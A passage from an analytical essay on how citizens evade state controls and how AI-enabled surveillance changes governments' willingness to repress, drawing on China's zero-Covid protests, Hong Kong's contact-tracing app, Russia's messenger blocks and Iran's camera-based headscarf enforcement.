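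People evaded the system by showing guards a screenshot of an old green code, borrowing a phone, or avoiding fever medicine because buying it could trigger an order to get tested. Such evasion can do unusual damage to a policy that aims for zero infections. Suppose each infected person would infect ten others without controls. If controls prevent 92% of these infections, each person infects 0.8 others and the outbreak shrinks. If evasion lowers the figure to 88%, each person infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, 100 cases would have become about 11 at 92% and about 620 at 88%. Nobody knows how much evasion contributed to the spread in China, though, and Omicron also spread among people who followed every rule.

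Complaints spread more visibly than quiet noncompliance. During Shanghai's lockdown in the spring of 2022, residents banged pots at their windows, and users reposted *Voices of April*, a video of recorded complaints, faster than censors could remove it. Lockdown also reduced people's uncertainty about one another, because everyone in a sealed apartment block knew that the neighbours were sealed in too, whereas a person who secretly resents a tax can't tell who else does.

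In the summer of 2022, local officials in Henan province discredited China's Covid health code by using it against protesters. Several rural banks had frozen customers' deposits after a corruption scandal. Depositors who planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest found that their codes had turned red, although they had no connection to an outbreak. This happened to more than 1,300 depositors. After an outcry that reached state media, the city punished five officials. Depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou in July, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities soon began repaying smaller accounts.

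The depositors were organised and made public demands, so their protest was not quiet noncompliance. But the case shows that an automated sanction can stop a protest before it starts, and that using it this way can reduce trust in a government. Millions of people who had never heard of the banks learned that an official could turn their codes red for political reasons. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the episode as one of the moments when people stop believing in an all-seeing and impartial machine.

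In October 2022 a man hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the Covid controls and called for Xi Jinping's removal. Police took him away, and censors blocked even indirect references to the bridge. People then copied his slogans onto the walls of public toilets, one of the few public places without cameras. People usually have to give up some safety to encourage others, but these writers gave up little because readers couldn't tell who had written the slogans. Later that month, workers fled a huge Foxconn factory in Zhengzhou during an outbreak, and many walked home across fields and along highways to avoid checks on public transport.

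On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. The Wire China's *What China’s Zero-COVID Drama Foreshadows* (2022) reports that locked doors and blocked entrances had kept them from escaping, and calls the protests that followed the largest against the government since the Tiananmen movement of 1989. In several cities people held up blank sheets of paper. Their meaning was clear, but the sheets had no words that police could cite as an offence. Some crowds in Shanghai went further and called for Xi and the party to step down.

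Haenle (2022), in *China's Zero COVID Policy Is a Double-Edged Sword*, calls the fire the proximate cause of the unrest and notes that resentment had already been building. A threshold model would predict this. The fire gave people the same grievance on the same day, though it probably did not create many new opponents of lockdown. Videos of the first crowds then spread through social media before censors could catch up, and showed people elsewhere that others had begun to protest.

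Writers disagree about whether the government should have foreseen the protests. Lo and Tiberghien (2022) write in *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* that the protests took the party leadership by surprise. Patricia Thornton, a political scientist who studies China, argues that the rising discontent was "neither unforeseen nor unpredictable", and that party leaders ignored their own advice about visible dangers. Both can be right, because leaders can know that people are unhappy without knowing that they are about to act. Kuran's theory explains why leaders might not foresee protests, but it would be a poor excuse for not knowing that people were unhappy.

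### Why the controls ended

On 7 December, less than two weeks after the fire, the government cut back compulsory testing, made lockdowns a last resort and stopped requiring the health code in most places. According to The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023), the government was by then clearly moving away from zero tolerance.

The case for crediting the protests with hastening the end of zero-Covid rests mainly on timing. The South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* quotes Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a Communist Party newspaper, who considers the protests a major factor in speeding up the policy's relaxation. Beijing has never openly admitted this. The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) also says the protests probably contributed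 significantly, but adds that leaders may have wanted the wave of infections to pass before the national legislature met in March.

The economic and medical pressures were older and probably stronger. Minxin Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, names three main motives for ending the policy: its prohibitive cost to the economy, its failure against a more infectious variant, and a weaker political reason to keep it after the party congress in October. Xu, in *China’s Changing COVID-19 Policies*, stresses shifting class interests. Official daily case counts, which were incomplete, had reached a record of about 40,000 by late November. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* (2023) estimates that about 97% of the population caught the virus in December, so the old controls had been holding back an outbreak that even a slight loosening would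 have released.

The order of events gives some support to both sides. According to an official timeline from the state news agency Xinhua, described in The Spectator, leaders discussed loosening controls on 10 November, two weeks before the fire. Xinhua has an interest in showing that the party did not give in to crowds, but leaders did publicly announce a partial relaxation on 11 November, which shortened quarantine. However, several cities tightened controls again later that month as cases rose, and it was not clear before the protests that the leadership would accept mass infection.

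The virus and the cost of fighting it would probably have ended the policy within months, even without protests. The protests probably ended it weeks sooner and more abruptly. Pei blames the poor preparation on the leadership's wish to stage a successful party congress, but a government in less of a hurry might also have vaccinated more old people first. Quiet evasion contributed indirectly at most, perhaps by making outbreaks harder to contain. People also learned from the open grumbling of 2022 that their frustration was common.

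Protesters had got a control programme withdrawn, but they had not won any limit on the government's power to bring one back. The authorities kept the cameras and phone records, detained or pressured some participants, and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as tightening politically while relaxing administratively. Swamping the police protects a crowd only while officers have to deal with everyone at once, and recorded data lets them return to participants later, one at a time. Some protesters in Beijing told reporters that officers had contacted them because their phones had been near the demonstration.

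## When noncompliance makes the state escalate

Police in Beijing could contact protesters after the 2022 marches because phone records made them easy to find. The easier punishment becomes, the less defiance a government has to tolerate. In the simplest account, a ruler escalates when he expects doing so to prevent greater losses than enforcement and backlash would cause. The repression threshold is the level of noncompliance at which this becomes true.

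### How AI moves the threshold

Suppose that each driver who registers at a false address costs the town 200 a year in unpaid charges. The town could check addresses against rent contracts and electricity bills for 250,000 a year, which would stop 80% of the evasion. With N evaders, it would recover 160N. The checks would also make enemies, and a large group of angry people finds it easier to unite than a small one, so suppose that the backlash costs the town 0.01N². The checks are then worthwhile if

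$$160N > 250{,}000 + 0.01N^2$$

This holds between about 1,760 and 14,240 evaders. Below that range there is too little money to recover, and above it the town would lose more to the backlash than it gained.

If software halves the cost of checking, the lower limit falls to about 820, while the upper limit rises only to about 15,180. The town used to leave 1,500 evaders alone but now pursues them, although their behavior has not changed. Cheaper enforcement therefore mainly threatens small-scale evasion.

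A smaller backlash, by contrast, mainly raises the upper limit. Suppose checking still costs 250,000, but software picks out the suspicious addresses and leaves everyone else alone, which halves the backlash. The lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit rises to about 30,350, so a crowd of 20,000 evaders is no longer safe. Software that accused thousands of honest drivers would increase the backlash and lower the upper limit.

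AI can also increase the loss from each evader. If the police start to rely on the town's plate records, the authorities lose more than an unpaid charge when someone gives a false address. Doubling the loss per evader moves the limits to about 800 and 31,200.

No government knows these figures, and the curve for the backlash is a guess. The upper limit exists only if the backlash grows faster than the number of evaders. A government that keeps evaders from finding one another may not face an upper limit.

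### Threats, crackdowns and prevention

In this example only the town makes a decision, but people also guess what a government will do and adjust their behaviour. Pierskalla (2009), in *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation*, models this as a game. An opposition group decides whether to protest, the government concedes or represses, and the group then backs down or mobilises its wider support for an open conflict. After repression, it fights on only if

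$$(1-\pi)\,B_o > c_{esc}$$

where π is the government's chance of winning, $B_o$ is the value of taking power and $c_{esc}$ is the cost of mobilising. If power is worth 10 and mobilising costs 4, the group fights only if the government's chance of winning is below 60%. A government with a 70% chance can repress safely. If repressing also costs it less than conceding, the group foresees this and never protests. A government with a 50% chance will usually prefer to concede. Nobody suffers repression in either case, so a quiet country may have a very strong government or one that gives way in time.

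In Pierskalla's game, repression occurs when the group underestimates the government. The group protests, a strong government represses it, and the group retreats. The conflict can turn violent when Pierskalla adds a third party, such as an army that might stage a coup. A weak government then avoids concessions because they would reveal its weakness to the army. Since it represses just as a strong government would, the group can't tell which kind it faces and may risk a fight.

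People who quietly break rules have no organisation that could fight, so in Pierskalla's terms they are a group that would find it very hard to mobilise. The government can always repress them safely, and their protection depends entirely on repression being worse for the government than tolerance. A government might also punish trivial evasion to look firm to a third party.

Governments also decide how harshly to repress. Ritter (2010), in *Conflict Processes and Courts*, treats this as separate from the decision to repress at all, an argument she developed in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (2014). In her model a ruler offers a group a share of something they both want. If the group refuses, each side chooses how hard to fight. When the ruler represses, the severity is

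$$r^* = \frac{p\,(2ck-k^2)}{8c}$$

where p is his chance of staying in power, and c and k measure how efficiently he represses and the group dissents. With both efficiencies at 1, a ruler with an 80% chance of survival represses twice as hard as one with a 40% chance, because he can afford to spend the resources. But he fights less often. Ritter simulated 1,024 combinations of the other settings at each level of security. Rulers preferred conflict to a bargain in 874 of them when their chance of survival was 20%, and in 499 when it was 80%. Her tests on international data from 1990 to 2004 supported the distinction.

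Better tools have a similar effect in this model. If the ruler's efficiency doubles from 1 to 2 while his chance of survival stays at 80%, severity rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the group's effort falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Open conflict also becomes less likely. A state with good surveillance might therefore crack down rarely but very harshly, and an observer who counted crackdowns would think it was becoming less repressive.

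Most AI-enabled control acts earlier than this, before anyone has made a demand. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government that spends effort r on preventing opposition while a group spends effort p on organising it. The government falls if prevention fails and the group then succeeds. Technology lowers the costs of both. In a simple version, prevention works with probability r, an opposition that escapes it succeeds with probability p, and each side's cost is its effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the efforts are

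$$r = \frac{t^2}{1+t^2} \qquad p = \frac{t}{1+t^2}$$

| Technology, t | Chance that prevention works | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% |

As technology improves, it helps the opposition at first and the government later. Preventive repression rises throughout, partly because it becomes easier and partly because the government expects a more capable opponent. Dragu and Lupu prove that the second reason is enough by itself, since even a technology that helps only the opposition leads to more preventive repression. They suggest that a messaging app like WhatsApp might be such a technology, which a government would rather block. A government would welcome a technology that helps only itself, such as face recognition.

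Rulers have to rely on security agencies to prevent threats, and the staff of those agencies have their own interests. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) distinguish two ways agents can exploit their position: using political influence to take a larger share of the ruler's gains, or enriching themselves through corruption that costs the ruler nothing directly. Both the ruler and the agent do better when corruption is impossible, because corruption distorts the agent's incentive to prevent threats. An officer who sells exemptions lets evaders escape, so automatic records that make bribes harder to hide would probably strengthen a dictator.

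### Repression that nobody sees

A government can also reduce the backlash by hiding its repression. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) models activists who decide whether to organise and a regime that then concedes, represses openly, or represses in secret at some extra cost. Open repression reveals to the public that an organised movement exists and that joining it might work. If the public sees neither a concession nor a crackdown, it cannot tell whether anything happened.

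Suppose that activists organise in 500 out of 1,000 cases, and that concealment is cheap enough for the regime to use it against 100 of them. With plausible values for the rest of the model, the regime represses another 244 openly and concedes to 156. If concealment becomes easier and the regime uses it in 300 cases, open repression falls to 122 and concessions fall to 78. Total repression has risen from 344 cases to 422, while the visible part has halved. (In the full model the number of activists who organise would change too.)

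Titova and colleagues offer evidence from Brazil's military regime between 1964 and 1979. In years when the regime secretly killed more opponents, it tended to censor a smaller share of the books that Brazilian authors submitted. The correlation of −0.45 is suggestive, but it comes from 16 annual figures, and banning books is not a close substitute for killing opponents.

Titova and colleagues also estimate repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Open repression rose while their index of total repression stayed close to its maximum, so they infer that more of the repression was hidden in the earlier years. The index equals 1 minus a term that depends on how much public approval of the opposition drops from month to month. If approval fell from 30% to 29% and the police repressed people openly on 40% of days, the index would be 0.994. If the police did so every day, it would be 0.986. The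 index stays near its maximum whenever opinion changes slowly, so it is weak evidence of how much repression was hidden. The polling data also come from a firm with links to the Russian government, and the researchers present the estimate only as a proof of concept.

The theory applies well to automated sanctions, many of which are easy to conceal. A blocked account or an undelivered message produces no arrest for a bystander to film. But secrecy is a drawback for a state that wants a whole population to obey, because a hidden penalty doesn't deter anyone else. Such a state would ideally notify each offender privately, for example with an automatic fine sent to her phone, so that she knows she was noticed but not how many other offenders there are.

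### Whether repression deters or provokes

Researchers still disagree about how large the backlash tends to be. Some of the studies Pierskalla reviews found that repression increased protest, others that it reduced protest, and others that it had its greatest effect at moderate levels. Ritter thinks some of these contradictions arose because scholars confused how often governments repress with how severely they do it. Ritter and Conrad add in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that when a government stops much dissent in advance, the dissent that still occurs is a poor guide to how it responds.

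Zhukov (2023) begins with the Russian campaign in Chechnya after 1999, in which the government's methods ranged from demolishing houses to shelling, and some villages gave in quietly while others fought back harder. He argues that government violence provokes more opposition up to a certain level and deters it beyond that. Moderate crackdowns would then be the most dangerous kind for a ruler. This resembles the way punishment costs rise and then fall when an authority raises penalties in small steps.

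*The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* examined how governments in 149 countries responded to dissent between 1977 and 2002. Guerrilla warfare raised the risk that a government would turn to state terror, but demonstrations, strikes, riots and revolutions did not. People who evade rules are presumably even less likely to provoke state terror, but a government can tighten control a great deal without it.

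Leaders may also hold back because they fear a backlash. *Anticipating backfire*, a dissertation on nonviolent dissent, argues that peaceful protesters tend to be more like the general public than armed rebels are, so the public is more likely to object when the government represses them. Quiet noncompliers are often even more ordinary, but they are at a disadvantage because the public rarely sees them punished or thinks of them as a group.

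Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2024) show that several mechanisms can produce backlash, and that observers cannot necessarily tell which one is at work, even when the backlash itself is clear. After a crackdown, for instance, people might protest because it angered them or because it convinced them that the government was afraid.

All this research concerns protest and rebellion. Evaders who are punished have easier options than protesting, since they can obey or find another way to evade. Most of the people in Freiburg who had withheld their census forms obeyed, while some people in Hong Kong found other ways to evade.

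### Hong Kong's entry app

Hong Kong introduced LeaveHomeSafe, a contact-tracing app, in November 2020. Users scanned a code at the door of a restaurant or shop, and the app warned them if an infected person had been there at the same time. The government said the records stayed on the user's phone. In February 2021 it allowed restaurants to stay open later if they displayed the code, and customers could scan it or write down their name and number.

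People began evading the rule before it took effect. Cheng and Ng reported that at least two imitation apps were online the day after the announcement, letting customers show a waiter a convincing screen without recording anything. One phone dealer sold 50 cheap handsets in a week instead of the usual ten or so, according to the Taipei Times (2021), as people bought a second phone just for the app. A medical workers' union handed out leaflets calling for a boycott, but the people who bought second phones or used imitation apps acted on their own.

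Restaurant owners in Hong Kong doubted that they could make customers comply. They faced a fine or jail if they failed to display the LeaveHomeSafe code (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021), but a waiter had little reason to inspect a customer's phone. Still, most people who went out had to use the app sometimes, and downloads passed three million in a city of about seven million (The Standard, *Over 3 million people have downloaded LeaveHomeSafe tracing app*).

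On 21 October 2021 the government announced that from 1 November most people entering a government building would have to use the app. One reason it gave, in *App needed to enter govt premises* (2021), was that people had been writing incomplete or false details on the paper forms. Children, older people and disabled people could still use the forms, but other visitors could not, even if they had filled them in honestly.

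Police arrested five people at Immigration Department headquarters on the first morning. Lo, Low and colleagues reported that three were government employees and two were contractors, all held on suspicion of using false documents, which carries up to 14 years in prison. Police had already arrested a 34-year-old woman the previous weekend, according to Coconuts' *5 people, including civil servants, arrested over fake LeaveHomeSafe app*. The fakes soon returned as a website that could scan a venue's code and generate a page like the real one, according to The Standard's *Fake LeaveHomeSafe resurfaced on internet*.

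From 9 December the government extended the requirement to every restaurant that served diners, as well as to gyms, cinemas, beauty parlours and many other places. Evasion was probably a minor reason. The official announcement, *Government announces "LeaveHomeSafe" mobile application arrangements in Cap. 599F premises*, stressed new variants and the goal of zero infections, and Hong Kong was also in talks about reopening its border with mainland China. Beijing loosely fits the role of Pierskalla's third party, because it could keep the border shut, which gave the city's government reason to look strict.

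In 2022 the new chief executive, John Lee, went further. People had been able to protect themselves by using nicknames in the app, but Global Voices reported that his government would require real names and add health codes like the mainland's. These changes brought the app much closer to what the boycotters had feared.

The requirement to scan codes ended for reasons that had little to do with evaders. The government dropped it on 14 December 2022, a week after Beijing had dismantled most of its own controls. In its announcement, *Government adjusts five anti-epidemic measures*, the government cited the state of the epidemic and the need to resume normal economic activity. Rappler (2022) noted that business groups, diplomats and many residents had complained that the rules hurt the city's competitiveness. For two more weeks, people still had to show proof of vaccination to enter many places.

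Evasion gave some people relief, but it also helped the government justify taking away the paper form. The effect of the arrests is harder to assess because nobody counted the fake screens before and after them. A handful of prosecutions could not have caught everyone, but each evader now risked prison for a few minutes of privacy.

### Messengers in Russia

Russia's government once gave in to evasion, then returned with better tools. In April 2018 a court ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security service the means to read users' messages. Telegram kept moving its traffic between servers rented from companies such as Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, responded by blocking nearly 20 million internet addresses. This disrupted shops and other unrelated services, but Telegram mostly kept working. Many officials continued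 to use it, and Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

The government had already started to make another attempt easier. A law that took effect in November 2019 required internet providers to install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor inspect and slow down traffic centrally. This meant it could target one app without cutting off other services that shared its hosting.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Roskomnadzor blocked Facebook and Instagram, and many Russians turned to VPNs. In a 2025 survey by the independent Levada Centre, about a third of respondents said they used one. The government mostly left VPN users alone and tried to make the tools harder to get. In March 2024 it banned promoting ways around its blocks, and that July Apple removed some VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. Roskomnadzor blocked the messengers Signal in August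 and Viber in December.

In June 2025 President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating a national messenger, and the government chose Max, an app made by the state-controlled technology company VK. In August Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters and saboteurs used them. From 1 September, shops had to sell phones and tablets with Max already installed. On the same day, deliberately searching for "extremist" material became an offence punishable by a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, and using a VPN to commit a crime became an aggravating circumstance, though using a VPN was otherwise still legal.

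Schools and public offices meanwhile began to move their group chats to Max, so parents had to install it to find out about homework. VK counted tens of millions of registered users within a few months. Registrations measure how effectively the state could push people onto the app, but not what they did there. A parent can read the school chat on Max and talk politics through a VPN, much as people in Hong Kong kept a second phone for the entry app.

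In February 2026 Roskomnadzor slowed Telegram further, and the Kremlin confirmed that it had blocked WhatsApp, which claimed about 100 million users in Russia. Many people again turned to VPNs and proxy servers. The loudest objections came from the government's own side, including soldiers and pro-war bloggers who relied on Telegram. The governor of Belgorod, a border region under Ukrainian attack, worried that warnings would reach residents more slowly.

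The policy closely matches Dragu and Lupu's prediction. The government blocked apps that helped people communicate out of its reach and promoted one that it could supervise. Circumvention did not stop the government from escalating after 2020, but it probably influenced how it escalated. Punishing tens of millions of VPN users would have been expensive and unpopular, so the government made it harder to find VPNs and to avoid using Max.

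### What favours escalation

Rulers escalate most readily to defend a rule they regard as vital. China's leaders did so over birth limits, which they enforced through coercion and later by making officials' careers depend on enforcement. Hong Kong's leaders did so while their goal was zero infections. In the town's calculation, a vital rule means a high loss per evader, which extends both ends of the range in which escalation is worthwhile.

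Escalation is also more likely when the violators are few or easy to single out. The five people arrested at the Immigration Department had to show their phones at a guarded entrance, and three of them were government employees. A small group also tends to have fewer supporters. Easy identification matters most when the group is small, because it makes even a few evaders worth pursuing.

The ability to withhold essential services may matter more than the ability to find people. When a restaurant door or a school chat requires an app, the state no longer has to look for those who refuse, because they either exclude themselves or come forward and comply. A doorkeeper does the checking at the business's expense, so limits on how many sanctions officials can impose no longer protect violators. Violators can still get through if the doorkeeper doesn't look closely, which is why fake app screens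 worked in Hong Kong's restaurants but failed at the Immigration Department.

Finally, a government can escalate more easily where people cannot challenge it in court or at an election. The Germans who boycotted the 1983 census could turn to a court that the government obeyed, while Hong Kong's evaders could only hope for a change of policy. But Ritter found that judicial independence alone does not protect people's rights, because rulers obey a court only if they expect to be punished for ignoring it. Her model also implies that a court can make repression rarer but harsher, since a ruler who expects to be punished for any violation may choose a more severe one.

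China's treatment of VPNs shows that a government can consider a rule vital and still see no need for everyone to obey it. The Communist Party regards control of information as vital, internet providers can detect much VPN traffic, and no court or election would prevent a crackdown on users. Yet the authorities have mostly pursued sellers. In December 2017 a court in Guangxi jailed one, Wu Xiangyang, for five and a half years. Police have fined some ordinary users, but most have little to fear if they only read foreign websites. Exporters and scientists need those websites, and people who read them in private do the party limited harm.

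### What favours tolerance

The Chinese case suggests that a state tolerates evasion when it benefits from what the evaders do, as Vietnam's did when families farmed collective land for themselves. A state is also more likely to tolerate evasion when the evaders include people the ruler depends on. Russian officials used Telegram during the first ban, and soldiers' complaints made the later restrictions more awkward. Violators without such allies are safer when they are very numerous, resemble everyone else, and can't be punished without disrupting services other people need, as blocking 20 million internet addresses did.

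Governments tolerate this kind of evasion only while their reasons for doing so last. Telegram had been protected by the collateral damage that blocking it caused, but equipment that could slow a single app removed most of that damage. A government may also tolerate evasion because it cannot yet measure it. Officials who learn from new software that a fifth of a city ignores a rule may feel obliged to act, even if that many people have ignored it for years.

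Elections do not guarantee that a state will tolerate noncompliance either. During Prohibition in the United States, millions of people drank illegally, juries often sympathised with them, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. In 1929 Congress nevertheless raised the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling alcohol from six months in prison and a $1,000 fine to five years and $10,000. Supporters of the ban were well organised and cared more about it than most drinkers did, and they blamed its failure on weak enforcement. In 1932 voters chose a president and a Congress committed to repeal, and Prohibition ended in December 1933.

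## Iran's headscarf rules as a test case

Iran is the closest thing to a direct test of whether open noncompliance can withstand AI-enabled control. Headscarves have been compulsory for women since soon after the Islamic Revolution of 1979, and the penal code sets a penalty of a fine or up to two months in prison. Iranians cannot vote out the rule the way Americans voted out Prohibition, because unelected clerics can overrule the president and parliament. Since 2022 a great many women have openly broken the rule, without leaders or instructions, and the government has used road cameras, text messages, drones, a reporting app and face recognition against them.

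### From protest to habit

In September 2022 Tehran's morality police arrested Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. She died in custody on 16 September. Protests broke out across the country, and some women burned their scarves in the street. Security forces crushed the movement. A UN fact-finding mission documented 551 deaths, including those of 68 children, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*.

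Quiet noncompliance with the headscarf rules began before the protests. AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) recounts that for about a decade many women had been pushing their scarves back and wearing closer-fitting clothes, which is the behaviour Bayat had in mind when he wrote about nonmovements. After the crackdown, many stopped wearing the scarf altogether. MPR News' *Women across Iran are refusing to wear headscarves* (2023) reports that by March 2023 women around the country were going about their business with their hair uncovered, despite posters in airports, malls and rest stops telling them to cover it.

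An uncovered head, unlike a muddy number plate, is visible to everyone on the street, so each woman who goes without a scarf shows other women that it can be done. In AFP's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom* (2026), Niyusha, a 57-year-old jewellery shop worker, comes close to describing her own participation threshold. "I'm not wearing one here because I see other women without hijabs," she said in downtown Tehran. She covers up in places where she sees that women are expected to.

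In RFE/RL's *Iran's Streets 'Transformed' As More Women Shun The Mandatory Hijab*, the journalist Zeinab Rahimi said that women who went without a hijab at first kept a scarf in their bag or round their shoulders in case the morality police approached them. By late 2025, she said, many had stopped carrying one. RFE/RL interviewed 12 women in seven cities, and other reports rely on similar interviews and on social media videos. The reports consistently indicate that more women are going uncovered, but this evidence cannot show what share of Iranian women do so.

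### Cameras, texts and tow trucks

The government took the morality police's vans off the streets while the protests continued. According to IranWire, the vans' mere presence had become inflammatory, so police instead closed businesses that served uncovered women. RFE/RL's *Mission Of Iran's Morality Police Has Ended* (2022) reported that on 5 December 2022 the unit's spokesman said its mission had ended but the authorities needed new methods.

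The main new enforcement method came in April 2023, when police announced that they would use cameras to identify women not wearing headscarves. Police used a car's number plate to find its registered owner, who received a text message warning that a woman in the car had broken the rule. After further offences, the owner could be ordered to keep the car off the road, and police could seize it.

In June 2023 a police spokesman said that in the first two months police had sent almost a million warnings, ordered owners to take 133,174 cars off the road temporarily, seized 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Amnesty International quoted him the following month. His figures amount to one seizure for every 500 warnings. If recovering a car cost its owner the equivalent of 100 hours' work, the expected loss per warning was about 12 minutes' work, though the risk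 was higher for women who received several warnings. Warnings far outnumbered seizures because sending texts can be automated, while each seizure takes an officer to stop the car, a truck to tow it and somewhere to keep it.

Police then assigned more people to enforcement. By March 2024, Amnesty International reported, they had seized tens of thousands of cars. Women described police chases, long queues to get a car back and written promises to obey. In July 2024, officers in the northern city of Noor tried to confiscate the car of Arezoo Badri, a mother of two, over an earlier headscarf violation. They shot and seriously injured her after she reportedly failed to stop.

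The police figures do not show how many women covered their hair after a warning. The cameras' role is also uncertain. Two years after the announcement, UN investigators said only that road cameras were "believed" to be involved in the search for uncovered women, according to AccessWDUN. The texts were real, but some could have begun with an officer or an informer noting down a plate.

The system also identifies cars by their license plates, so if a woman's father or husband owns the car, he gets the warning and may pressure her to comply. Plate readers cannot identify women on foot, but in 2025 women in Isfahan reported receiving warnings after walking outside without a headscarf. Digital rights researchers suspected that the authorities were tracking phones or reading identity cards at a distance, but nobody outside the government has established how the authorities identified the women.

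### The Noor Plan

Street patrols returned in July 2023, as an official confirmed in RFE/RL's *Iranian Women Continue To Defy Head-Scarf Law As 'Morality' Patrols Return*. In April 2024 the police began a tougher campaign, the Noor ("light") Plan. Much of the enforcement was done in person. RFE/RL reported complaints that officers had smashed car windows with batons and that motorcycle patrols had confronted people aggressively. It also described lines of "hijab guards" in Tehran's metro, women in black chadors and green sashes who picked out uncovered passengers. A classified Interior Ministry document linked these guards to the state.

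The UN mission's March 2025 report is the main source on the campaign's technology. The tools differ considerably in how much they automate and in how strong the evidence for them is.

The investigators confirmed that Nazer, a police app, exists by obtaining a copy. Police officers and vetted members of the public use it to report uncovered women in vehicles, entering the place, time and number plate. The police system then texts a warning to the vehicle's owner. Nazer automates the paperwork, but a person still has to spot the woman and decide whether her scarf has slipped too far. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*. On a bus, though, the number plate identifies the bus company, not the passenger.

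Face recognition has fallen furthest short of what officials promised. In September 2022, shortly before Amini's death, the Guardian reported that the government planned to use it on public transport to find women who broke the dress code. The best-documented use that followed was at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. Face recognition is much easier to use there than on a crowded street, because students enter through a gate one at a time, and the university can keep their photographs on file and discipline them.

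Drones appeared over Tehran and southern Iran in April 2024, according to Iran International. A drone can show police where uncovered women are gathering, but unless it can also identify them, officers have to go there to enforce the rules. Shaheen Sardar Ali, one of the UN investigators, called the surveillance "very far-reaching and highly intrusive" in UN News' *Iran protests*. Her judgement is about women's rights, which surveillance can violate even if it does little to change what women wear.

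These tools did poorly by the outcome that mattered to the government. More women were going without headscarves in the autumn of 2025 than before the Noor Plan, in small cities as well as large ones. The tools may have slowed the change, since Rahimi noted that a significant number of women still covered their hair for fear of retribution.

### The law that the government shelved

Parliament had meanwhile been working on a harsher law, the Hijab and Chastity Law. It voted for the law in September 2023, and the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that can veto legislation, approved it a year later. Truthdig's *In Defiance of the Law, Iranian Women Shed the Hijab* dates its passage to 2023 and RFE/RL to 2024, and either date is defensible. The law provided for long prison terms, heavy fines and travel bans, and empowered police to use face recognition.

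Fines and travel bans are much easier to automate than car seizures. A border computer can turn a traveller back without an officer having to chase her, so the law might have closed the gap between a million warnings and 2,000 seizures. It was due to take effect in December 2024, but that month the Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, suspended it. RFE/RL attributes the decision to fear of provoking unrest.

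The suspension left the older rule in place, and officials have contradicted each other about whether it still applies. In March 2025 the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, said that a revised law would end the street patrols but that hijab laws remained in effect, Shafaq News (2025) reported. That October Mohammad Reza Bahonar, a member of a council that advises the supreme leader, infuriated hard-liners by saying there was essentially "no compulsory hijab law in force".

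### The killings of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, protests began over a currency crash and falling living standards. They spread to all 31 provinces and turned into calls for the government's overthrow. On the evening of 8 January, the government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines. People could no longer learn what was happening elsewhere, and security forces killed many more protesters from that night on. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) includes accounts from witnesses who saw officers fire into crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns.

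Estimates of the death toll vary widely. On 21 January the Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, a state body, announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called "rioters". A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible counted over 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* refers to reports of tens of thousands without naming their sources. The mission has not settled on its own figure. The official number is best read as a minimum, since the government had strong reason to keep it low and refused to let the mission's investigators into the country. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, acknowledged that "thousands" had died.

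By mid-February, according to the same human rights estimate, the authorities had arrested over 50,000 people. The judiciary had referred 10,538 for prosecution. Headscarves did not set off these protests, and nothing shows how far three years of open defiance had prepared people to join them. To stop the protests, the government shot people and cut off communications for everyone instead of relying on precise surveillance. The shutdown must also have blocked the government's own warning texts.

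### War and the empty patrols

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a large air campaign against Iran. An Israeli strike killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The heaviest fighting lasted about 40 days, until a ceasefire in early April, but by September American attacks and a naval blockade were again putting pressure on the country.

*Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, CNN, 2026) reports that women without headscarves often appeared at pro-government rallies and in state media during the fighting. One carried an Iranian flag and said she was proud of her husband in the military. By the end of June, the patrols had largely vanished from the streets of major cities. Government offices still enforced the rule, though loosely. A Tehran woman told RFE/RL that an employee at the door of a finance office had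 asked her to put on a scarf and added, "You can remove it when you leave." In the conservative city of Mashhad, officers still told women to cover up at the Imam Reza Shrine and in the hotels and bazaars around it, but not in cafes or on public transport.

From the summer, parts of the state began to push back. They went after businesses more than women:

- On 19 July authorities closed at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran, according to the rights group HRANA, and by the end of the month Iranian media had reported closures in half a dozen cities.
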